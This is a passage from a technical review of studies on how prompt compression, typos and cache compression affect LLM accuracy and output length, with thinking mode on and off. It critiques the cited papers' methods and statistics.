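| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2 | 41.2 | −5.0 | none | 25.5 |
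| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.1 | 13.3 | 17.8 | 57% | 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.4 | 24.6 | −2.2 | none | 14.9 |

With only nouns and numbers left in the prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 18.9% and every other model scored below 10%. At the 15-token level, no model scored above 1.1%.

The paper classes two of the eight models as reasoning models: Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. At the telegraphic level, they lost 57% and 51% of their clean scores, the largest shares of the eight.

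### Why those results don't isolate reasoning

Adeyemi and colleagues grouped Qwen3.5-9B with the reasoning models because its ordinary answers were terse, which mattered for their analysis of wording. But it ran with its thinking mode off, so for this question it is an instruct model, and its relative loss, the largest in the table, should be counted with the instruct group.

Conversely, the paper counts GPT-5.4 as a non-reasoning model, but OpenAI bills for reasoning that users don't see. On full BoolQ questions in the second arm, its visible replies averaged about 56 tokens, while the bill implied about 198. The paper's list of model versions also identifies this model as an August 2025 release of GPT-5, so it's unclear which model produced the scores. If we sort the models by whether they actually reasoned, the two reasoning models lost 51% and 9% of their GSM8K scores. The 9% loss was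 the smallest of any model whose accuracy fell.

A comparison of GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, which come from the same developer, is also inconclusive. GPT-5.4 lost fewer points than GPT-4o on GSM8K (8.0 against 15.4) but many more on the MMLU questions, where it fell from 62.7% to 44.2% while GPT-4o fell from 32.1% to 27.7%.

The instruct model closest to DeepSeek-R1-Distill is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is about the same size and also from the Qwen family. These are their scores before and after telegraphic compression.

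| Benchmark | R1-Distill | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Extra drop (points) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.9 → 20.7 | 77.4 → 46.8 | −9.4 | 51% against 40% |
| BoolQ | 30.0 → 14.4 | 77.4 → 60.9 | −0.9 | 52% against 21% |
| CommonsenseQA | 33.3 → 14.8 | 45.1 → 29.7 | +3.1 | 56% against 34% |
| MMLU (science) | 20.9 → 11.5 | 22.7 → 14.8 | +1.5 | 45% against 35% |

R1-Distill lost a larger share of its full-prompt score than the instruct model did on all four benchmarks, but it lost fewer points on two of them. Its scores on the full prompts are also suspiciously low. It scored 30% on BoolQ, where the questions are yes/no and guessing would give about 50%.

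The token cap is the likely reason. R1-Distill's chain of thought counted towards the same cap as its answer, and the cap was only 400 tokens even for full questions. Althoubi's Qwen3 models used an average of 6,324 tokens per problem with thinking on, so a 400-token cap would probably cut off many chains before they reached an answer. The cap also fell with each level of compression, to 300, 200, 150 and finally 20 tokens, so the scores don't isolate the effect of compression from that of the lower cap.

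The second arm kept the questions intact, used the same caps and instructed the models to reply in the clipped style. It suggests how much the cap and the demand for brevity could lower scores on their own. R1-Distill's GSM8K score fell from 51.3% at the 400-token cap to 5.0% at 150 tokens and 0.3% at 20. GPT-4o, which had no long reasoning chain to fit under the cap, scored 91.5%, 88.9% and 57.5% at the same three caps. Another reasoning model, Kimi-K2.6, used its whole allowance on reasoning and returned no visible text for 99–100% of the questions once it was instructed to be brief. Adeyemi and colleagues left it out of their averages.

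The caps affected instruct models too. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 147 tokens on CommonsenseQA when the cap was 150, and exactly 20 when the cap was 20, so many of its replies must have stopped mid-sentence. The cap therefore partly explains its collapse at the deepest levels.

Some scores are also unreliable because the scoring script could not read many of the answers. The system prompt (the standing instruction sent with every question) asked for an accurate and complete answer but did not specify a format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.2% on full GSM8K problems under that prompt, and 97.1% under the second arm's prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final line beginning "Answer:". On CommonsenseQA, the script could read only 3.7% of Sonnet's answers to the full questions, which explains its accuracy of 1.0%. In 45 of the 80 combinations of model, benchmark and arm, the script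 read fewer than 95% of the answers to uncompressed questions. Sonnet's apparent gain from compression on GSM8K may only mean that the script could read more of its answers to compressed questions.

The paper's own measure of robustness doesn't help either, because doing well on telegraphic questions lowers a model's score. The measure is accuracy when the reply is telegraphic divided by accuracy when the question is telegraphic. GPT-5.4 has the lowest ratio of the four commercial models, 1.59, and the paper calls it the least robust of them. Sonnet's ratio is 2.71, largely because it averaged only about 34% on telegraphic questions, compared with about 58% for GPT-5.4.

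Adeyemi and colleagues repeated part of the test with LLMLingua-2, but only on three instruct models. At a retention ratio of 0.5, accuracy was 20–35% on GSM8K and 6–7% on ARC-Easy, where the compressor deleted the letters that label the answer options. At a milder ratio of 0.8, close to that of the telegraphic filter, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 66% on GSM8K, compared with 46.8% after the filter.

### Shorter prompts can lead to longer answers

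*CAVEWOMAN* gives firmer evidence on cost. Models often answer a compressed prompt at greater length than the full one, which is called output expansion, and developers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. The cost of a question is

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

so compression saves money only if

extra output tokens < input tokens saved × (input price / output price)

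GPT-5.4's listed prices were $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Telegraphic compression removed an average of 15.3 input tokens per question. Because output tokens cost eight times as much, a reply that is about 1.9 tokens longer cancels that saving. GPT-5.4's replies grew by 18.0 tokens. Over a million questions, compression therefore saves about $19 on input and adds $180 on output. The table gives the same calculation for all four commercial models, averaged over the five benchmarks.

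| Model | Input tokens saved | Extra output tokens | Break-even point | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 0.1 | 3.8 | −2.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.7 | 9.9 | 3.1 | +3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 3.1 | +5.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.3 | 18.0 | 1.9 | +15.4% |

At this level of compression, the worst benchmark cost 1.8 times as much as with full questions, and under stronger compression it cost about 2.7 times as much. The paper calls input compression a "strict lose-lose", which is slightly too strong because GPT-4o became cheaper, though also less accurate.

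Cost per question understates the loss when accuracy falls. On CommonsenseQA, Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $914 per million full questions and $1,016 per million telegraphic ones, or 11% more. Its measured accuracy fell from 52.3% to 20.4%, so the cost of a million correct answers rose from about $1,750 to about $4,980.

GPT-5.4 is the only one of the four models whose hidden reasoning is billed, according to the paper, and its output grew the most. This is consistent with reasoning models thinking for longer when a prompt is damaged. But one model is too few to establish a pattern, and GPT-5.4's output grew by only about five tokens more than Sonnet's. Much of the difference in cost comes from GPT-5.4's prices.

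### Does output expansion need a reasoning model?

*Compression Method Matters* (Johnson, 2026) reports far larger expansion, in models that were apparently not reasoning. Its compression method was truncation, which keeps the first words of the prompt and drops the rest. At a retention ratio of 0.3, the sprint problem would become *James runs 3 sprints of 60*, with no question.

To explain why some prompts suffer more than others, Johnson defines an "instruction survival probability". Divide the prompt into segments and give each one a weight *w*ⱼ for its importance, with the weights adding up to 1. If *ψ*ⱼ is the probability that the compressor keeps the whole of segment *j*, then

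*Ψ* = *w*₁*ψ*₁ + *w*₂*ψ*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*ψ*ₖ

Truncation makes each *ψ*ⱼ either 1 or 0, because a segment counts as surviving only if it ends before the cut. In MBPP, the set of basic Python tasks, a prompt averages 30 tokens, so a ratio of 0.3 keeps 9. A general opening ("Write a Python function to solve this task") takes up the first 8 tokens and survives. The task description that follows runs past the cut, so it doesn't count as surviving. Johnson gives the opening a weight of 0.15, so *Ψ* is 0.15.

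HumanEval, another set of Python tasks, puts the function's name and inputs first. Johnson gives this segment a weight of 0.72 and reports *Ψ* as 0.72. But the segment runs to token 12 and the prompt is cut at about token 10, so by the paper's definition the segment doesn't survive and *Ψ* should be 0. The formula therefore doesn't give the reported ranking. The weights are also assumptions, as Johnson acknowledges. The general idea is still sensible, since a model that sees most of a function's name and inputs has more information about its task than one that sees only "Write a Python function".

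These are the average reply lengths in tokens for the full prompt and at a ratio of 0.3.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-4o-mini | Mistral-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 18 → 1,020 (56×) | 22 → 39 (1.7×) | 36 → 168 (4.7×) |
| HumanEval | 25 → 131 (5×) | 29 → 48 (1.7×) | 38 → 162 (4.2×) |
| GSM8K | 60 → 684 (11×) | 33 → 70 (2.1×) | 49 → 266 (5.4×) |

The DeepSeek model was almost certainly not a reasoning model. The paper calls it DeepSeek-Chat and cites the technical report for DeepSeek-V3, not the one for DeepSeek-R1. Its replies to full prompts averaged 18 to 60 tokens, too short for a long chain of thought. GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-Large are also instruct models, so the study has no reasoning model for comparison. If its figures are right, a model's output can grow enormously when the prompt is compressed, even if the model wasn't trained to reason.

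There are reasons to doubt the figures, though. Johnson capped replies at 1,024 tokens and reports a mean of 1,020.4 on MBPP with a standard deviation of 98.7, but with that cap and mean the standard deviation can't exceed about 61. The accuracy scores are even harder to explain. Truncation at 0.3 removes the whole task description from an MBPP prompt and leaves the same few opening words every time, yet GPT-4o-mini reportedly passed the tests on 75% of the tasks. A model can't write dozens of different functions correctly from the same prompt, so either the prompts weren't truncated as described or the scores are wrong.

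The expansion on HumanEval also depended on the set-up. In an earlier pilot with ten prompts, a different system prompt and a higher cap, DeepSeek's replies shrank from 123 tokens to 68. So the 56-fold figure is weak evidence even about DeepSeek-Chat.

### Do reasoning models follow instructions better in short prompts?

One result seems to favour reasoning models. Baxi (2025), in *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, asked nine models to explain concepts such as recursion and photosynthesis in exactly 35 words. GPT-5.1 rewrote each prompt at five lengths, from about 135 words to about 2. Three models, including GPT-5.1, scored each reply out of 10 for keeping to the word limit and, separately, for explaining the concept correctly. The main finding is that three reasoning models, o3, GPT-5 and o4-mini, beat the rest by 27.5%.

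That figure measures how well the models kept to the word limit, not whether their answers were right. It is also larger than the 12% difference between the overall averages, which were 8.20 for the reasoning models and 7.30 for the others across all five lengths. It roughly fits only the middle length of about 27 words, where Baxi puts the reasoning models above 7.5 and the others at about 6.0.

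Those rounded figures would mean that the reasoning models both scored higher and dropped less. If they scored 7.5 at the middle length and the other models scored 6.0, the averages across the other four lengths would be about 8.4 for the reasoning models and 7.6 for the others. The reasoning models would then be 0.8 points ahead at those lengths and lose 0.9 points at the middle length, while the others would lose 1.6. But compression didn't steadily reduce compliance for the nine models as a group. They averaged 8.03 with the full prompt, 6.54 at the middle length and 8.12 with the shortest prompt, which was about two words.

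The paper's own follow-up experiment contradicts even the smaller drop. At the same middle length, but on a scale from 0 to 1, o3 scored 0.29, GPT-5 0.17 and o4-mini 0.16. On the earlier scale these would be 2.9, 1.7 and 1.6, far below 7.5. The follow-up also has a different list of models, including another reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, which had the lowest score of the nine at 0.08. With it included, the four reasoning models average 0.175, slightly below the 0.188 average of the other five.

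When Baxi removed phrases asking for "comprehensive" and "helpful" answers from the system prompt in the same experiment, every model's average rose to at least 0.95. The problem at the middle length had more to do with that wording than with whether a model could reason. The 27.5% advantage therefore doesn't show that reasoning models cope better with compressed prompts.

### A compressed cache is not a compressed prompt

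Research on saving memory offers a better comparison. When a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token. When processing later tokens, the model uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens matter and the values to draw information from them. It stores both in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. For long texts this cache takes up a lot of memory, and several methods shrink it by discarding the entries for tokens that seem unimportant.

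Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Integrity Matters*, applied five such methods to two descendants of Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary instruct version and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Because the two models share a base, this is a matched comparison, unlike the others so far. The table gives GSM8K accuracy averaged over the five methods.

| Share of cache kept | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Share of score lost | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Share of score lost |
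|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.4 | – | 79.5 | – |
| 40% | 67.3 | 3% | 77.1 | 3% |
| 30% | 64.1 | 8% | 74.7 | 6% |
| 20% | 60.3 | 13% | 69.2 | 13% |
| 10% | 58.4 | 16% | 51.4 | 35% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more robust to cache compression than instruct models, but their evidence comes only from the harshest setting, where the reasoning model lost 11 points and the instruct model lost 28. When at least 20% of the cache was kept, the two models lost nearly equal shares of their scores.

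The two models may not have answered the same questions. All of R1-Distill's compressed-cache scores are multiples of 1/300, which suggests a sample of 300, while the instruct model's scores fit the full test set of 1,319. A smaller sample would make R1-Distill's scores noisier. With one method, H2O, it scored higher with 10% of the cache (55.7%) than with 20% (49.3%). Still, a 17-point difference is too large for sampling alone to explain, and the reasoning model did better with all five methods at the 10% setting.

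The result doesn't carry over directly to compressed prompts, because compressors delete tokens before the model reads the prompt, whereas cache methods discard their entries afterward. By the time a cache method discards the entry for the second 3 in the sprint problem, the model has already computed the vectors for "times" and "week" with access to that 3, and those vectors may still carry some of its information. Cache methods can also keep different tokens in different layers, so a token missing from one layer may survive in another. Most of these methods select tokens using the model's own attention, whereas a prompt compressor works without access to the answering model.

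Worked examples in the prompt also reduced the loss. The instruct model's figures in the table come from prompts with eight examples. With a single example, its accuracy at 10% of the cache fell from 71.5% to 4.5%. Liu and colleagues report no one-example results for the reasoning model, so its advantage might not hold for a word problem given without examples.

They also argue that instruction tuning makes a model more fragile, because the untuned base model lost only 17% at the 10% setting. But every figure in the base model's arithmetic results also appears in the paper's code generation results, so they probably pasted the wrong numbers. The comparison between R1-Distill and the instruct model is unaffected, but this explanation of it is left without support.

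### The nearest test with thinking on and off

*CAVEWOMAN* and Johnson's study both found longer replies to shortened prompts. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested longer prompts instead, and did switch thinking on and off in the same model. With thinking on, Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on MATH-500 shrank by 53%, from an average of 8,003 tokens with the ordinary prompt to 3,762 with the longer one. With thinking off, its replies shrank by only 19%, from 1,664 tokens to 1,348.

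That comparison measures output length, not accuracy, and it involves adding text to the prompt, whereas compression deletes it. It does show that changing the prompt can affect a model's output length much more with thinking on than with thinking off. If compression lengthened the chain of thought by a similar proportion, the token cap would cut off answers mostly in thinking mode.

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap to run on a hybrid model like this one, with a generous token cap. It would need to separate compressed problems that still contain every necessary fact from those that don't, because a difference in accuracy would show which mode handles compressed text better only if no necessary facts were missing.

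## Does thinking help or hurt when the prompt contains typos?

Researchers have tested typos, but not compression, on the same model with thinking on and off. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found that keyboard typos lowered GPT-5.4's scores by an average of 14.8 points with thinking on and 9.3 with it off. They used only 100 questions per benchmark, so the gap could be due to chance. Studies of other kinds of noise have found that thinking helps, or that its effect depends on the model.

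### How much damage do typos do?

Zhu and colleagues first tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with three kinds of noise. Keyboard noise replaces one character of a word with a neighbour on the keyboard, so "sprints" might become "sprimts". A swap exchanges two adjacent characters, as in "sprnits". Filler insertion adds phrases such as "um" without changing the original words. The noise rate, the share of words affected, ranged from 5% to 30%. At 10%, two of the 20 words in the sprint problem would contain a typo.

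Two of the four benchmarks, BoolQ and GSM8K, also appeared in the compression studies. In PIQA, the model chooses which of two methods achieves an everyday physical goal, and in HellaSwag, it chooses which of four endings best continues a passage. These are the average accuracies of the four models at a noise rate of 10%, with 1,000 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Clean | Keyboard noise | Swaps | Filler |
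|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 85.9 | 76.7 | 78.7 | 85.8 |
| PIQA | 79.7 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 79.0 |
| HellaSwag | 61.6 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 61.8 |
| GSM8K | 68.6 | 55.7 | 44.4 | 68.2 |

A person can still read the text at 30%, but GSM8K accuracy fell to 19.1% under keyboard noise and 11.2% under swaps. PIQA accuracy fell to about 50%, which is what guessing would give.

Other tests of instruct models had more mixed results. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) also found large losses on mathematics at a 10% typo rate, but Qwen models' scores barely changed on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. In *LANTERN* (2026), Phi-4 lost 9.79% on a set of reasoning puzzles, while some smaller models gained slightly. Size did help in Zhu and colleagues' own tests. Llama-3.3-70B lost only 1 point to keyboard noise on GSM8K, though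 it still lost 13 to swaps.

Instruct models vary so much that comparing unrelated models reveals little about reasoning. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on 500 short user requests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 25.9 points when the requests contained typos. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost only 1.3, but its direct predecessor, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, lost 11.7. DeepSeek also built its distilled model on a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics, so that model differs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in more than its chain of thought.

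### GPT-5.4 with thinking off and on

OpenAI lets users set how much GPT-5.4 reasons, so Zhu and colleagues could test the same model with reasoning set to "none" and "high", both at a noise rate of 10%. The table shows accuracy before and after keyboard noise, and the last column shows the extra drop under swaps.

| Benchmark | Thinking off | Drop | Thinking on | Drop | Extra drop | Extra drop, swaps |
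|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88 → 77 | 11 | 89 → 70 | 19 | +8 | +2 |
| PIQA | 95 → 79 | 16 | 91 → 83 | 8 | −8 | −6 |
| HellaSwag | 83 → 77 | 6 | 86 → 63 | 23 | +17 | +11 |
| GSM8K | 97 → 93 | 4 | 96 → 87 | 9 | +5 | +8 |
| Average | 90.8 → 81.5 | 9.3 | 90.5 → 75.8 | 14.8 | +5.5 | +3.8 |

With swaps, the average score fell to 85.8% with thinking off and 81.8% with it on. The clean averages are nearly equal, so absolute and relative drops lead to the same conclusion. Keyboard noise lowered the score by 10% relative to clean prompts with thinking off and by 16% with it on.

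Zhu and colleagues conclude that thinking amplifies the damage from typos, but the effect varies by benchmark. Most of the average extra drop with thinking comes from HellaSwag. Without HellaSwag, the extra drop shrinks to 1.7 points under keyboard noise and 1.3 under swaps. On PIQA, thinking made the drop smaller under both kinds of typo.

The paper's explanation is that a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. It counts HellaSwag as a multi-step task, which would fit, but choosing the most likely ending to a passage doesn't obviously take many steps. GSM8K problems do take many steps, yet the extra drop under keyboard noise was only 5 points on that benchmark. A token cap is another possible cause, and the paper gives no reply lengths for GPT-5.4 that would rule it out.

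The same study tested GPT-4o, an instruct model, with and without a request to reason step by step. Keyboard noise lowered its scores by an average of 5.3 points either way. Swaps lowered them by an average of 2.8 points when it answered directly and 5.3 when it reasoned, and all of that difference came from GSM8K. GPT-4o scored only 42% on clean GSM8K problems when it answered directly, so its score had less room to fall. With reasoning it scored 90% on clean problems and 70% on problems with swaps, which was still well above the 40% it scored on problems with swaps when it answered directly.

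### Could the gap be chance?

An accuracy *p* measured on *n* questions has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The average extra drop combines sixteen accuracies (four benchmarks, two modes, clean and noisy), each from 100 questions. If we treat them all as independent, its standard error is

SE = ¼ √(Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / 100) = ¼ √(1.944 / 100) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points

The extra drop of 5.5 points (5.4 from the paper's rounded averages) is therefore about 1.6 standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval from −1.3 to +12.3 points. If thinking made no difference to the loss, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 11% of the time. The result for swaps is weaker, at 3.8 points with a standard error of 3.3. The HellaSwag figure is just over two standard errors from zero, but it is the largest of eight comparisons, and the largest of eight will often look large by chance.

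The evidence is slightly better on which mode scores higher on mistyped prompts. Thinking mode scored 5.8 points lower under keyboard noise, with a standard error of 2.8.

These calculations don't account for the fact that both modes answered the same questions. A paired analysis would score each question +1 if typos made only the thinking mode lose a correct answer, −1 if they did so only in the other mode, and 0 if they affected both modes equally. (A score of ±2 is possible but should be rare.) Over the 400 questions these scores add up to 22, which is the extra drop of 5.5 points, and the standard error is roughly the square root of the number of non-zero scores, divided by 400. The published averages don't show how many scores were non-zero, so the extra drop may or may not be statistically significant. If 60 questions scored +1 and 38 scored −1, the standard error would be 2.5 points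 and the drop would be significant. With 90 and 68, it would be 3.1 points and the result would remain uncertain.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives another reason to look at individual questions. When its tests added irrelevant text to prompts, overall accuracy changed little, even though some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Its averages also suggest that reasoning doesn't make the drop in accuracy larger. With the added text, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 2.1 points with reasoning off and by 0.3 points at high effort.

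*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tests models on exact tasks about letters, such as counting characters or recognising palindromes, in text without typos. After four worked examples, Qwen3.6-27B classified 95.2% of 800 strings correctly with thinking off and 88.6% with it on. The paper's figures imply that 55 strings were right only with thinking off and 2 only with it on. The standard error of the gap is 1.35 points if we treat the runs as independent, but pairing the results by string reduces it to 0.94.

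Thinking can hurt even on clean text when a task depends on individual letters. Nearly all the extra errors came from the model rejecting real palindromes. But when the prompt had no worked examples, thinking raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%. On the four easiest tasks, Gemma4-31B scored almost the same with and without thinking.

*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort raised its consistency across equivalent versions of logic prompts by 16.8 points in a paired comparison (95% interval 14.7 to 18.8). Those prompts contained no typos, but a similarly narrow interval for the keyboard-noise result would settle whether the extra drop is real.

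### How a typo could do so much harm

A typo changes how the tokenizer splits a word. "Sprints" might be one token, while "sprnits" might become "spr", "n" and "its". Zhu and colleagues call this fragmentation, and they argue that it harms the model because the pieces carry the wrong content and draw attention away from the rest of the prompt.

Attention weights add up to 1 and determine how much information a model takes from each earlier token. When 10% of words contained swaps, damaged tokens received 10% of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B and 31% in Qwen3.5-9B. Zhu and colleagues call this attention diversion. In one GSM8K problem, typos lengthened the prompt from 48 to 63 tokens, and the fragments received 67% of the attention in four middle layers. Llama answered 4 instead of 14.

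That example is extreme. Words that later receive typos already attract some attention when spelled correctly, and in one of the paper's checks, adding the typos raised their share of attention only from 7.9% to 12.1%. The amount of diverted attention also doesn't track the loss of accuracy across tasks. Llama's attention was diverted less on GSM8K than on BoolQ, but its accuracy fell more on GSM8K.

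Typos both lengthen and fragment a prompt, so the study included a control for length. Llama-3.1-8B answered 500 GSM8K problems in five versions.

| Version | Average tokens | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 0 | 69.4 |
| Filler | 63 | 0.010 | 68.6 |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 0.010 | 66.2 |
| Keyboard noise | 62 | 0.080 | 64.2 |
| Swaps | 62 | 0.079 | 68.2 |

The filler result supports the claim that a few extra tokens do little harm. The evidence that fragmentation does harm is much weaker. Prompts with keyboard noise scored 2 points below prompts with the same length of padding, but the standard error is about 3 if we treat the runs as independent. Prompts with swaps scored 2 points above the padded ones despite eight times the fragmentation.

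The drops in this control are also far smaller than those in the study's other experiments with the same model, benchmark and noise rate.

| Experiment with Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Questions | Drop, keyboard noise | Drop, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1,000 | 18.0 | 27.8 |
| Length control | 500 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Replacing damaged tokens | 100 | 38 | – |
| Restoring attention and content | 100 | – | 34 |
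| Prompt repair | 100 | 16 | 14 |

Zhu and colleagues say that some of their experiments used different question samples and prompt templates. Sampling alone can't explain a loss of 27.8 points in the main test and 1.2 in the control. Whatever caused most of the loss in the main test was largely absent from the control, so the control can't identify it.

They also fitted a regression to 4,160 answers that had been right on clean prompts. Fragmentation was the best single predictor of which answers became wrong, even after they adjusted for prompt length. But the data mixed noise rates from 5% to 30%, and prompts with more typos have both more fragments and more wrong letters, so it is hard to tell whether the fragments themselves caused the errors.

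*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) provides better evidence that tokenization matters. Accuracy fell to 3.2% when one letter "A" was inserted at a time, well below the score when two were inserted together. The single letters had often merged with their neighbours into misleading tokens. The anomaly disappeared when the experimenters forced the model to read the same text one character at a time.

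### Restoring attention, content or both

To separate the two kinds of harm, Zhu and colleagues ran each problem with and without swaps, then copied the attention pattern, the content (the vectors that represent the tokens) or both from the clean run into the damaged one. The table gives the resulting change in GSM8K accuracy in percentage points, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Model | Lost to swaps | Attention restored | Content restored | Both restored |
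|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | −14 | +19 | +24 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | −6 | +6 | +13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | −13 | −6 | +10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −23 | +3 | −7 |

Clean attention on its own lowered accuracy in all four models, significantly in three. It directs the model to the right positions, but those positions still hold the wrong tokens. The attention that fragments attract may also be useful. Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Word Form Matters* that models rebuild scrambled words mainly from their letters, using specialised attention heads (parts of a layer that compute separate attention patterns). When Zhu and colleagues reduced attention to tokens with unusual internal representations, GSM8K accuracy fell by up to 31 points.

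Restoring both attention and content helped three models more than expected from the separate effects. Zhu and colleagues infer that the two have to be repaired together. That seems reasonable, but the procedure was crude. A clean word and its misspelling often have different numbers of tokens, so the two runs line up only approximately. If the method works well, restoring both should recover nearly all the lost accuracy, but it recovered 45% to 71% in those three models and lowered accuracy further in Qwen3.5-9B. Restoring content alone recovered more than half the loss in Llama, so one repair can still help without the other.

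These experiments used open models and did not compare results with thinking on and off. They may explain why typos hurt performance, but not why thinking would make the loss larger.

### Some typos change the question

Swapping the digits of 16 gives 61, which no reader would recognise as a typo, and a model that solves the altered problem correctly gets no credit.

Much of the damage on GSM8K comes from typos that hit numbers. Of the problems that the four open models had solved without typos, they got 77% wrong when swaps hit a number and 33% wrong when they didn't. Once a regression included number hits, neither the share of damaged tokens nor attention diversion predicted failure. In a related test, Zhu and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to each problem and damaged either that sentence or the relevant text. Damage to the relevant text lowered scores by 21.0 points, compared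 with 2.5 points for damage to the irrelevant sentence.

Altered numbers may also explain why swaps lowered the open models' GSM8K scores by 24 points and keyboard noise by only 13, although the two did similar harm on the other benchmarks. This would make sense if keyboard noise mostly replaced letters rather than digits. Swaps lowered GPT-5.4's GSM8K score by 23 points with thinking on and 15 with it off, and some of the answers marked wrong could be correct answers to altered questions.

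Noise that fragments words but leaves numbers readable harms strong models much less. Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B text with simulated scanning errors, such as characters replaced by similar-looking ones. These errors caused three times as much fragmentation as swaps at their highest rate, but GSM8K accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model had seen similar fragments in training. In Tong, Xu and colleagues' *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku stayed near their maximum GSM8K scores with thinking off, even with a space between every pair of letters, which breaks up every word but keeps the digits in order.

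### Can the model repair the prompt first?

Zhu and colleagues tried several repairs on Llama-3.1-8B, with 100 questions per test. The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy compared with leaving the typos in place.

| Repair | BoolQ, keyboard | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, keyboard | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Prompt that mentions the noise | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
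| Llama-3.1-8B rewrites the prompt | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B rewrites the prompt | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changes of a few points mean little with samples this small, but the drop on BoolQ is real. Accuracy fell from 73% to about 12% when the 8B model rewrote parts of the passage that contained the answer. The larger model avoided this but recovered accuracy in only one of the four conditions. Spell-checkers have a different weakness, since a swap can produce another real word or lead the checker to pick the wrong one.

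A more elaborate program flagged words that were rare, surprising or unusually fragmented and replaced them with close matches from a dictionary. It restored about two-thirds of the damaged words correctly, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of eight tests and significantly reduced it in one. A wrong correction can do more harm than the typo because the result looks normal. None of these methods can recover a 16 that has become 61 unless something else in the problem reveals the correct number.

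If a thinking model tries to repair the prompt in its chain of thought, it should avoid the BoolQ failure because the original prompt is still in its context, as it is with compressed text.

### Where thinking helped

*CoLT* (Hu, Qin et al., 2026) found that reasoning reduced the damage from typos. The paper tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, on three benchmarks of questions about images. The model answered directly in one condition and wrote out its reasoning first in another. In the third, it used the paper's proposed method, latent reasoning, which replaces the written reasoning with three internal vectors. The paper compared the conditions by their average loss across the three benchmarks.

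| Damage to the question | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors in 5% of tokens | 7.7 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Spelling errors in 10% of tokens | 12.1 | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| 20% of tokens deleted, chosen for importance | 15.2 | 10.9 | 6.7 |

Scores with written reasoning were also higher on clean prompts, so their drop was smaller in relative as well as absolute terms. At the 10% error rate, scores fell 3.9 points less with written reasoning than without it.

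However, the written reasoning averaged only about 140 tokens, so this is closer to asking GPT-4o to reason step by step than to using GPT-5.4's high-effort mode. The image may also have supplied information missing from the damaged question. The results are oddly regular, too, because the loss with written reasoning is between 67% and 73% of the loss with direct answers in all 30 comparisons, whether the damage was a blurred image, a hidden patch, a misspelling or a deletion. Real test scores usually vary more than that, so the finding needs an independent replication.

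Tong and colleagues directly compared models with thinking on and off, using inserted spaces as the noise. The models compared two copies of a long document and listed the lines missing from the second. With thinking off, the scores of three model families fell as the spaces increased, reached a low point at moderate rates, and partly recovered when spaces separated nearly every letter.

Tong and colleagues suggest that models can process text either as words or as single characters, and do worst when the text is an irregular mixture of the two. To support this, they show that inserting spaces only after each word's first letter, a more predictable pattern, largely removed the U shape on ordinary prose. Extra spaces between words did no harm, and including worked examples of damaged text in the prompt didn't improve performance at the bottom of the U.

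Tong and colleagues tested thinking mode on 100 legal documents. It improved GPT-5.2's scores at every level of damage, but it didn't help Gemini 3.0 Flash in most conditions and sometimes lowered its scores. With thinking on, both models' curves still dipped in the middle. GPT-5.2's higher scores don't show that thinking reduced the drop caused by damage, since it may have raised clean and damaged scores equally. The paper gives only curves, without a table of values, so it is hard to calculate how much thinking changed the drop.

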